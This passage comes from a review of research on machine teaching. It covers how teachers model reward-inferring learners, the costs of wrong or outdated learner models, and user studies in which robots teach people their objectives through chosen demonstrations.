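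These gains depend on penalizing the teacher for longer demonstrations. When Grislain and colleagues set α to 0, a teacher that always showed everything did as well as one that knew the learner perfectly, and at 0.1 it came close. Extra information never harms these learners, so a teacher with unlimited time can show them everything.

A teacher may not have this option when the reward learner has constraints. In the star example, no single demonstration suits every learner, so the teacher would have to find out which learner it has even if it could give as many demonstrations as it liked.

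### A confident mistake after ten actions

With only ten actions to infer from, the approximate-model teacher did worse than the teacher that gave every learner the same demonstration, whatever the learner's view. For learners with a view of 3, its utility fell from 0.54 to slightly below zero.

Grislain and colleagues trace one such failure. A learner with a purple goal and a view of 3 happened to approach the yellow key while exploring, and the approximate-model teacher concluded that the learner could see the whole grid and wanted the yellow door. After ten actions, the teacher would have chosen a demonstration based on this mistake, which would have been little use to the learner.

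A simplified calculation shows how the teacher could become so sure. Suppose the learner takes four steps straight towards the yellow key. If it wanted that key and could see it, the approximate model would give each step a probability close to 1. If it were exploring, the model would give each step a probability of one third, because the model treats exploration as a random choice between left, right and forward. The four steps therefore multiply the odds that the learner wants the yellow key, rather than the true explanation that it is exploring, by about 3⁴, or 81. A teacher that knew how the learner explores might have expected the same four steps from exploration, in which case they would not be evidence for either explanation.

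More observation helped mainly because the learner eventually picked up a key, which reveals its goal under either model. The learner's view was harder to infer. The exact-model teacher identified it correctly more than 90% of the time after about 60% of an episode. The approximate-model teacher needed about 80% of an episode and levelled off at about 80% accuracy. Observing for longer corrects for a wrong model only if the learner eventually does something that the teacher can interpret correctly using that model.

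Grislain and colleagues also varied how strictly the approximate model assumes shortest paths. Teachers with very lenient models remained unsure of the goal until the learner took a key, and they guessed it less accurately before then. The utilities in the table come only from the strict version. A lenient teacher might have chosen a safer demonstration after ten actions because it was unsure of the goal.

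### When a tailored demonstration is worth the risk

Suppose a learner is of type A or type B. A demonstration tailored to A gives a utility of 0.9 if the learner is A and 0 if it is B, while a general one gives 0.6 in either case. If p is the probability of A, the tailored demonstration gives 0.9p on average, so it is better only if p is more than two-thirds. A teacher that considers A only somewhat more likely than B should therefore give the general demonstration.

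This rule depends on accurate probabilities. A teacher that is 95% sure of A, but right only half the time, expects a utility of 0.86 from tailoring and gets 0.45. It would have done better not to watch the learner. The approximate-model teacher made a similar mistake. It maximized expected utility correctly but used probabilities that were far too extreme.

The teacher may be able to keep watching before it chooses. The table shows its average gain from finding out the learner's type for certain and then giving the tailored demonstration to A and the general one to B.

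| Probability of A | Tailored now | General now | After finding out | Gain from finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The gain is largest at two-thirds, where the teacher has no reason to prefer either demonstration. The teacher should keep watching if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Observations that cannot change its choice are worth nothing, however informative they are. For example, a teacher that is 95% sure of A would still tailor the demonstration if new evidence lowered this to 80%.

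A teacher can also learn about the learner by teaching it instead of watching it. If the teacher gives n lessons and sees the result of each, it can start with the tailored demonstration and switch to the general one if that fails. Compared with giving only general lessons, a failure loses 0.6 once, while a success gains 0.3 in every lesson. Starting with the tailored demonstration is therefore better if p is above 2/(n + 2), which is a half for two lessons and one-sixth for ten. Teachers that discover constraints from a learner's responses also benefit from being able to use what they learn in later lessons. The calculation assumes that a failed lesson does no lasting harm.

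Sometimes the teacher can neither watch the learner for longer nor give another lesson. In a second experiment by Grislain and colleagues, a toy has 20 buttons, three of which play music. One kind of learner knows that three buttons play music, and another doesn't know how many do. Both press buttons at random until they are certain which ones play music, so they can behave identically for as long as the teacher watches. If they do, the teacher can't do better than assign a probability of one half to each kind of learner.

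Showing only the three musical buttons reduces utility by 0.09, so the learner that knows their number gets 0.91. The learner that doesn't know the number can't rule out the other 17 buttons, so it keeps pressing at random and gets 0.06 on average. Showing all 20 buttons reduces utility by 0.60 and leaves both learners with 0.40. If the two learners are equally likely, the short demonstration has the higher average utility, 0.49, so the teacher chooses it. A teacher aiming to guarantee an acceptable result with either learner would show all 20.

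The door-and-key experiment presents the same choice between the average and the worst case. Across the three views, the best single demonstration for the average learner has a mean utility of 0.42 after a full episode, but gives learners with a view of 3 only 0.14. Showing everything has a lower mean, 0.29, but never falls below 0.28. The average is the better guide if the teacher has reliable figures on how common each kind of learner is and can tolerate some failures. If those figures are unreliable, or a failure would be serious, the teacher has reason to prefer the demonstration whose worst result is highest.

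That security can be expensive, as it was for the cautious CONSERV teacher in the object worlds.

### Errors that matter once and errors that build up

A teacher's model of the learner will contain some errors, and Devidze and colleagues studied which ones do the most harm. Their learners classify items instead of inferring rewards. Each learner starts with a score for every hypothesis and multiplies that score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. The teacher chooses all the examples in advance, with just enough to bring the learner's error below ε according to the teacher's model.

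An error about the initial scores does limited damage. If every score the teacher assumes is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true one, the learner's final error is at most

ε · (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁).

Estimates that are off by up to 50% in either direction can therefore triple the error at most, for example from 0.001 to 0.003.

Devidze and colleagues prove that no such bound exists for the learning rate. Their proof uses two hypotheses, one always right and the other always wrong. Suppose the learner initially considers the wrong hypothesis 1,049 times as likely as the right one. Its learning rate is 0.5, but the teacher thinks it is 0.75. The teacher calculates that each example divides the odds by four, so ten examples should bring them down to 0.001. Each example actually only halves them, so after ten examples the odds are about even and the learner is wrong about half the time. Bringing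 the odds down to 0.001 would take 20 examples.

The error about the learning rate is so harmful because it enters the calculation with every example, whereas an error about the initial scores enters only once. Underestimating the learning rate is less serious because the learner still reaches the right answer, though after far more examples than necessary.

In simulations by Devidze and colleagues, the teacher failed mainly because it stopped at the wrong time, and less because it misjudged which examples were useful. They therefore suggest measuring the learner's actual progress and stopping when it has learned enough. This should also help with a reward learner that weighs evidence in a similar way, since the teacher could watch how it acts and continue teaching if necessary.

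Continuing to teach does not help if the learner can't represent or won't accept what the teacher is showing. The bound for initial scores also excludes a learner that gives the right hypothesis a score of zero when the teacher thinks the score is positive, because no value of δ₁ or δ₂ covers that error. A learner that lacks a feature of the reward is in much the same position. It seems sensible for a teacher to check what the learner can see and do before considering its speed.

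### When the learner has changed in the meantime

A model of the learner can also go out of date. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies a reward learner that several people teach in turn, such as a household robot learning to set the table from different family members. In each round, the teacher shows two arrangements and indicates which is better. The learner then lowers the probability of rewards that disagree with that choice.

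Suppose the learner considers 16 rewards equally likely, and another teacher rules out 12 of them while the first is away. When the first teacher returns, it chooses a comparison that would rule out 12 of the original 16. If these are the same 12, the learner learns nothing from the comparison. Mirenzi and Admoni measure how far a teacher has fallen behind by counting how many times the learner's possibilities have halved without the teacher knowing, which is two here. They prove that a comparison can fall short of the halvings the teacher expects from it by at most this number. The proof assumes that the answers contain no errors and that the learner completely discards every reward they contradict.

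Their simulations used four teachers who took turns of two rounds each. The number of rounds the learner needed to reach a fixed accuracy grew in proportion to the number of features. With 20 features, it needed about 16 rounds if every teacher always knew what it had learned, about 22 if each teacher knew only about its own lessons, and about 32 if it chose its own questions. Teachers with outdated knowledge therefore lost a little over a third of their advantage over letting the learner choose. Their error was fairly harmless because everything they taught was true, so they wasted rounds without misleading the learner.

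The learner can help by telling the teacher what it already knows. At the start of each turn, Mirenzi and Admoni's learner presents its own comparison, chosen to correct as much as possible of what it thinks the teacher has wrong. This reduced the number of rounds from 22 to about 19. A statement summarizing the learner's average belief did not help when there were 20 or more features, presumably because most of it matched what the teacher already thought.

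### How people misjudge robot learners

People who teach robots rarely know how the robot learns and have to infer it from the robot's behavior. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies to compare when a robot updated what it knew with when its teacher could see a change. The review is preliminary and some of its conclusions rest on a few studies, but it identifies two common mistakes.

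People sometimes believe that a robot is learning when it isn't. In three of the studies, the robots had fixed behaviour, but their gaze and quick responses made them look attentive. The teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to suit the robots, although this didn't affect what the robots did later.

People can also fail to notice what a robot has or hasn't learned. Teachers tended to repeat themselves when a robot collected all the demonstrations before learning from any of them. In one of the studies, people gave less redundant demonstrations, with less mental effort, to a robot that learned during the session and asked for the demonstrations it needed. A robot's visible behaviour can influence teachers even when it isn't learning. When another robot changed its position between demonstrations, people placed more importance on giving it varied examples.

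*Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites evidence that the mismatch between what people intend to teach and how robots learn is systematic. If so, a designer could predict likely misunderstandings and have the robot correct them.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to correct teachers' mistaken mental models of the learner with feedback. They asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time. The robot learned whatever pattern the tokens fit. Someone trying to teach it about different shapes might mistakenly show two circles and a square in three different colours, and the robot would learn about colours instead.

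Each person also wrote down what they were trying to teach. For one group, a language model compared this intention with what the robot had learned, and the feedback reflected any mismatch. These teachers achieved 81% of the maximum score, compared with 73% for those told only whether the robot had learned something and 68% for those who got neither kind of feedback. The difference between 81% and 73% was barely significant in a one-sided test.

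The feedback did not appear to help people understand the robot better. Asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, they rated their agreement at 2.1 on a five-point scale, slightly below the other two groups. They may have taught better because the feedback stopped them from repeating demonstrations that had worked by accident. A teacher can apparently improve without an accurate model of the learner, as long as it can see when a lesson has had the wrong result.

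Other studies have the robot correct the teacher's beliefs. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) argues that confusing feedback from a learner creates false beliefs on both sides, so the learner should consider what its teacher thinks it knows. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught more informatively when the learner did this, but the sessions were not significantly shorter and the teachers were no more confident.

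Mirenzi and Admoni also tested their statements on 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. The participants took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot learned a more accurate reward when it chose statements to correct the participants' beliefs than when it made no statements or summarized its average belief, though the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations). During the participants' own turns, the tailored statements still led to more improvement than no statements, but not significantly more than the summary. The robot chose its statements by assuming that people update their beliefs as its own algorithm does, so its model of the teacher may have been wrong too.

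## Testing learner models on people

A machine that teaches people has to predict how they will interpret its behaviour. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, may want to know whether the car will brake or speed up when it merges. The car could display its reward weights, but people would find it hard to work out its behaviour from a list of numbers, so several researchers have had machines teach by example instead. Using a more realistic model of the learner to choose the examples sometimes helped people predict what the machine would do, but the gains were modest and in some studies appeared only on difficult questions.

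### Asking about situations the teacher has not shown

A person who can repeat the demonstrations may still have inferred the wrong reward. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each step and 3 for going through mud. The robot takes a two-step detour around the mud, which shows that mud is at least as bad as two steps. Someone who thinks the mud penalty is 10 expects the same detour as someone who knows it is 3. If the detour takes four steps, the robot goes through the mud, but the person who thinks the penalty is 10 expects it to go around.

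Lee and colleagues use the same reasoning to measure how hard a question is. They rate a question as harder if fewer of the rewards that the learner might believe in lead to the right answer. Suppose a learner considers every mud penalty between 2 and 10 equally likely. All these penalties lead to the right route when the detour takes two steps, but only those below 4, a quarter of the range, do when it takes four. In rating the questions, Lee and colleagues assumed that participants had learned only whether each feature was good or bad. The 212 participants found the best route on 86% of the easy questions, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and were less confident about the harder ones.

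Testing a person in a new situation is not enough if it looks like a demonstration, because they may copy what the robot did in that demonstration. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* describes a teacher that checks understanding with scenes that contain distracting objects and look as different as possible from the demonstrations.

### People do not infer rewards exactly

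Suppose a car passes another at a distance of 20.0 metres, and under a slightly different reward it would have passed at 20.1. An exact learner rules out the second reward because a 20.0-metre pass is not quite optimal under it, but a person would not notice the difference.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, compared this exact learner model with approximate ones in simulated motorway driving. An approximate learner compares the trajectory it sees with the best trajectory under each candidate reward, by how much reward they earn, how far apart the car's positions are, or only whether the car makes the same manoeuvre. It then either discards candidates whose trajectories differ by more than a threshold, or makes each candidate less likely the more its trajectory differs. If the learner uses the second method and measures the difference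 in reward, it is equivalent to maximum entropy IRL, which many teaching algorithms assume.

For each model, the teacher selected the scenes that would best teach that kind of learner the car's reward. The exact learner needed only one scene. Huang and colleagues then recruited 191 people online, of whom 161 passed an attention check. After watching the scenes for one model, each person saw six new scenes and picked the car's trajectory in each from four options. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

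People scored highest after the lesson designed for a learner that compares positions and discards candidates that look clearly different. They scored significantly higher than people given the exact model's lesson (p = 0.025). Among the approximate models, lessons designed for those that compare rewards led to the lowest scores, although the differences between approximate models were not quite significant. The advantage over the exact model is probably somewhat overstated, because Huang and colleagues used the same answers to pick the best of five models. The exact model's group also saw only one scene, which may have lowered its scores. The number of scenes had almost no correlation with performance across the groups, but there were too few groups to rule out an effect.

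The best model's lesson was not significantly better than eight random scenes (p = 0.23). This may be because, as Huang and colleagues noticed, people who had seen the car only cut in front of others expected it always to do so. They did worse on scenes where it merged behind than people who had seen neither manoeuvre. An ideal learner would have used the reward to work out when the car would do each.

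The researchers therefore added scenes until the lesson covered the different manoeuvres. In a follow-up with 53 people after exclusions, this lesson beat the random scenes, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Random scenes that covered every manoeuvre were not significantly better than the original random scenes (p = 0.159). The six test scenes each required a different manoeuvre, so the improved lesson included an example of every manoeuvre tested.

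Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with the small, highly informative sets of demonstrations that Brown and Niekum's method selects. They taught 54 people three grid games with two or three demonstrations each. People who saw the most informative demonstrations found the best route on 61% of new grids, compared with 65% and 67% for those who saw less informative ones. The differences were not significant, but the results showed no sign of the advantage that the method would give an ideal learner. Participants also tended to rate the most informative demonstrations as less informative than the others.

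In a second experiment, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. People whose demonstrations went from easy to hard did no better overall than those who saw the reverse order or only highly informative demonstrations. The appearance of the scenes mattered more. People got 45% of the hard questions right when the scenes were uncluttered and changed little from one to the next, compared with 31% when they were cluttered and changed a lot. The researchers had deliberately made the cluttered set unhelpful, so the gain over ordinary demonstrations would presumably be smaller.

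### People who copy instead of inferring a reward

Even an approximate model of reward inference is wrong for someone who doesn't infer a reward at all. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied policy summaries, which show a machine's action in a few states so that a reader can predict its actions in the others. They produced one kind of summary for readers who infer a reward and plan with it, and another for readers who imitate what the machine did in the most similar state.

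Lage and colleagues asked 147 people to predict nine of the machine's actions that were not in the summary. In one task, the machine chose between combinations of two drugs for simulated HIV patients, based on six blood measurements. In the other, it moved around a grid of coloured tiles. The table compares the people's predictions with those of simulated readers on the same questions.

| Task | Simulated readers, matching summary | Simulated readers, wrong summary | People, imitation summary | People, reward summary | Guessing |
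|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 67–78% | 33% | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 78–100% | 11–22% | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, the imitation summary helped people get about one more answer right out of nine. When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% described looking for similar cases and only one person described inferring a goal. This makes sense, because it is hard to infer a treatment's aim without knowing how the drugs affect the measurements.

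On the grid, people did equally well with either summary, even though Lage and colleagues had picked questions on which simulated readers did much worse with the wrong one. The 20 people who described inferring a reward got 66% right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. But the first group did no better with the summary designed for them. The way people reasoned apparently mattered more here than which summary they saw, although people who understood the task may also have been better at describing a goal.

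Some participants used the wrong features. They thought, for example, that the machine was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour. A teacher that correctly models a person as inferring rewards can therefore still choose poor examples if it is wrong about which features that person uses.

The same person may also switch between methods. In Lee and colleagues' 2021 experiments, some participants described memorizing patterns, others described weighing penalties, and a few changed their approach between games. About a third of the comments described reward inference when people had seen two or three demonstrations per game, compared with about two-thirds when they had seen five. People may copy until they have seen enough to work out a reward. However, the tutorials had told participants that the machine was trading off rewards, which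 probably encouraged them to infer rewards.

### Demonstrations that contradict what the learner expects

A demonstration gives a learner new information only if it differs from what the learner expected. The usual algorithms for selecting demonstrations ignore this and compare the demonstrated route only with alternatives that differ from it by one move. A person who has just seen the delivery robot avoid mud is more likely to expect another complete detour, even a long one.

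In a 2022 study, Lee and colleagues tried to predict such expectations. The teacher samples rewards the learner might believe in, works out which route the learner would expect under each, and shows the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining rewards. It then updates its model of the learner and repeats. In the example, it would show the robot going through the mud to avoid a four-step detour, which puts an upper limit on the penalty.

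They compared this teacher with one that used the usual alternatives. Each teacher either introduced all the features at once or covered them two at a time before combining them. The table gives the percentage of best routes that participants found.

| How the teacher chose demonstrations | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual alternatives, all features at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |
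| Usual alternatives, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Learner's expectations, all features at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Learner's expectations, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

An ideal learner would have done equally well with all four teachers, because each set of demonstrations left the same range of possible rewards. When teachers considered people's expectations, people's average score rose from 37% to 44% on hard questions and fell from 90% to 83% on easy ones, with no significant effect overall.

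The drop on easy questions came entirely from the teacher that introduced all the features at once. Its first demonstrations may have been too surprising for people to understand. Introducing features gradually avoided the drop, but participants reported that these lessons took the most mental effort. People taught according to their expectations replayed demonstrations more often and took about half a second longer on each question.

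This teacher updated its model on the assumption that people had understood every demonstration. It never checked whether they had.

### Testing people during the lesson

The closed-loop teacher, from the same three researchers, does check the person's predictions. After a wrong prediction, it shows the correct route and a simpler demonstration, then tests the person again. If they are still wrong, it keeps testing and correcting them until they get a test right.

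The teacher needs a model of the learner that still works when a person's answers contradict the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations have shown that mud is as bad as two to four steps, and the person then predicts that the robot will go through mud to avoid a two-step detour. Almost no reward fits both the demonstrations and this answer, so a model that permanently eliminates rewards would have almost none left. The closed-loop teacher instead treats conflicting rewards as less likely without ruling them out. If an answer contradicts nearly all the rewards in its current set, it adds new ones that fit the answer.

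The researchers tested this teacher on 204 people, after excluding two, in two grid games. One group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance. A second also had tests and corrections, and a third had the full method. In every group, the typical number of demonstrations and tests was 11 in the easier game and 22 in the harder one. Everyone then predicted the robot's routes on new grids, and the researchers measured how much less reward each predicted route earned than the best route.

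This loss averaged 0.42 with fixed demonstrations, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full method. The full method was significantly better than fixed demonstrations, mainly because it reduced the loss from 0.62 to 0.33 in the harder game. The group with tests and corrections did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the extra demonstrations and how much from the tests and corrections.

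*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, adds two details that weaken the result. Scoring answers as right or wrong gave no significant differences, so the researchers used the loss in reward instead. The method may have made people's mistakes smaller rather than less frequent. The researchers also ran the full-method group first to decide how many demonstrations and tests to give the other groups, so the groups may have differed in more than how they were taught.

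People taught with the full method did not feel they understood the robot better than the other groups did. Participants in the 2021 study had also been poor judges of which demonstrations were informative. A teacher that relied on asking people whether they had understood would have missed both results. But tests can discourage people. In the harder game, the middle group rated its lessons less usable than the group with fixed demonstrations rated theirs, and several people in the middle group asked for more demonstrations. Being told they were wrong without further explanation may have frustrated them.

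*Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2023) extends this line of work to groups, where the teacher has to combine its estimates of what each member knows.

### How far the results extend

In these experiments, the grids were small and the driving scenes had only one other car. The rewards in the studies by Lee and his colleagues had three features, which participants knew in advance. The learner models in these studies also assume that people know everything about the task except the weights. The experiments therefore test how people infer a reward when they share the teacher's features and dynamics and have no constraints that keep them from following the teacher. Participants had difficulty even under these conditions, which suggests that a teacher facing a mismatch in features, dynamics or constraints will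 also have to deal with imperfect inference.

All the participants were online volunteers with little at stake, and nearly one in six of those in the first driving experiment could not say afterwards what the car's possible goals were. Engineers certifying a robot might pay closer attention. They would also have expectations about objects such as mud or batteries, which the grid experiments replaced with coloured shapes to avoid such expectations. These could make a lesson easier or harder, depending on whether the robot shares them.

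The tests came right after the lessons, so they don't show what people would remember a week later. This matters particularly for the closed-loop teacher, because practice tests are supposed to help people retain what they learn. Lee also concludes from differences between the games that the best method probably depends on the task, so a teacher would have to try its lessons on people in the task it is meant to teach.
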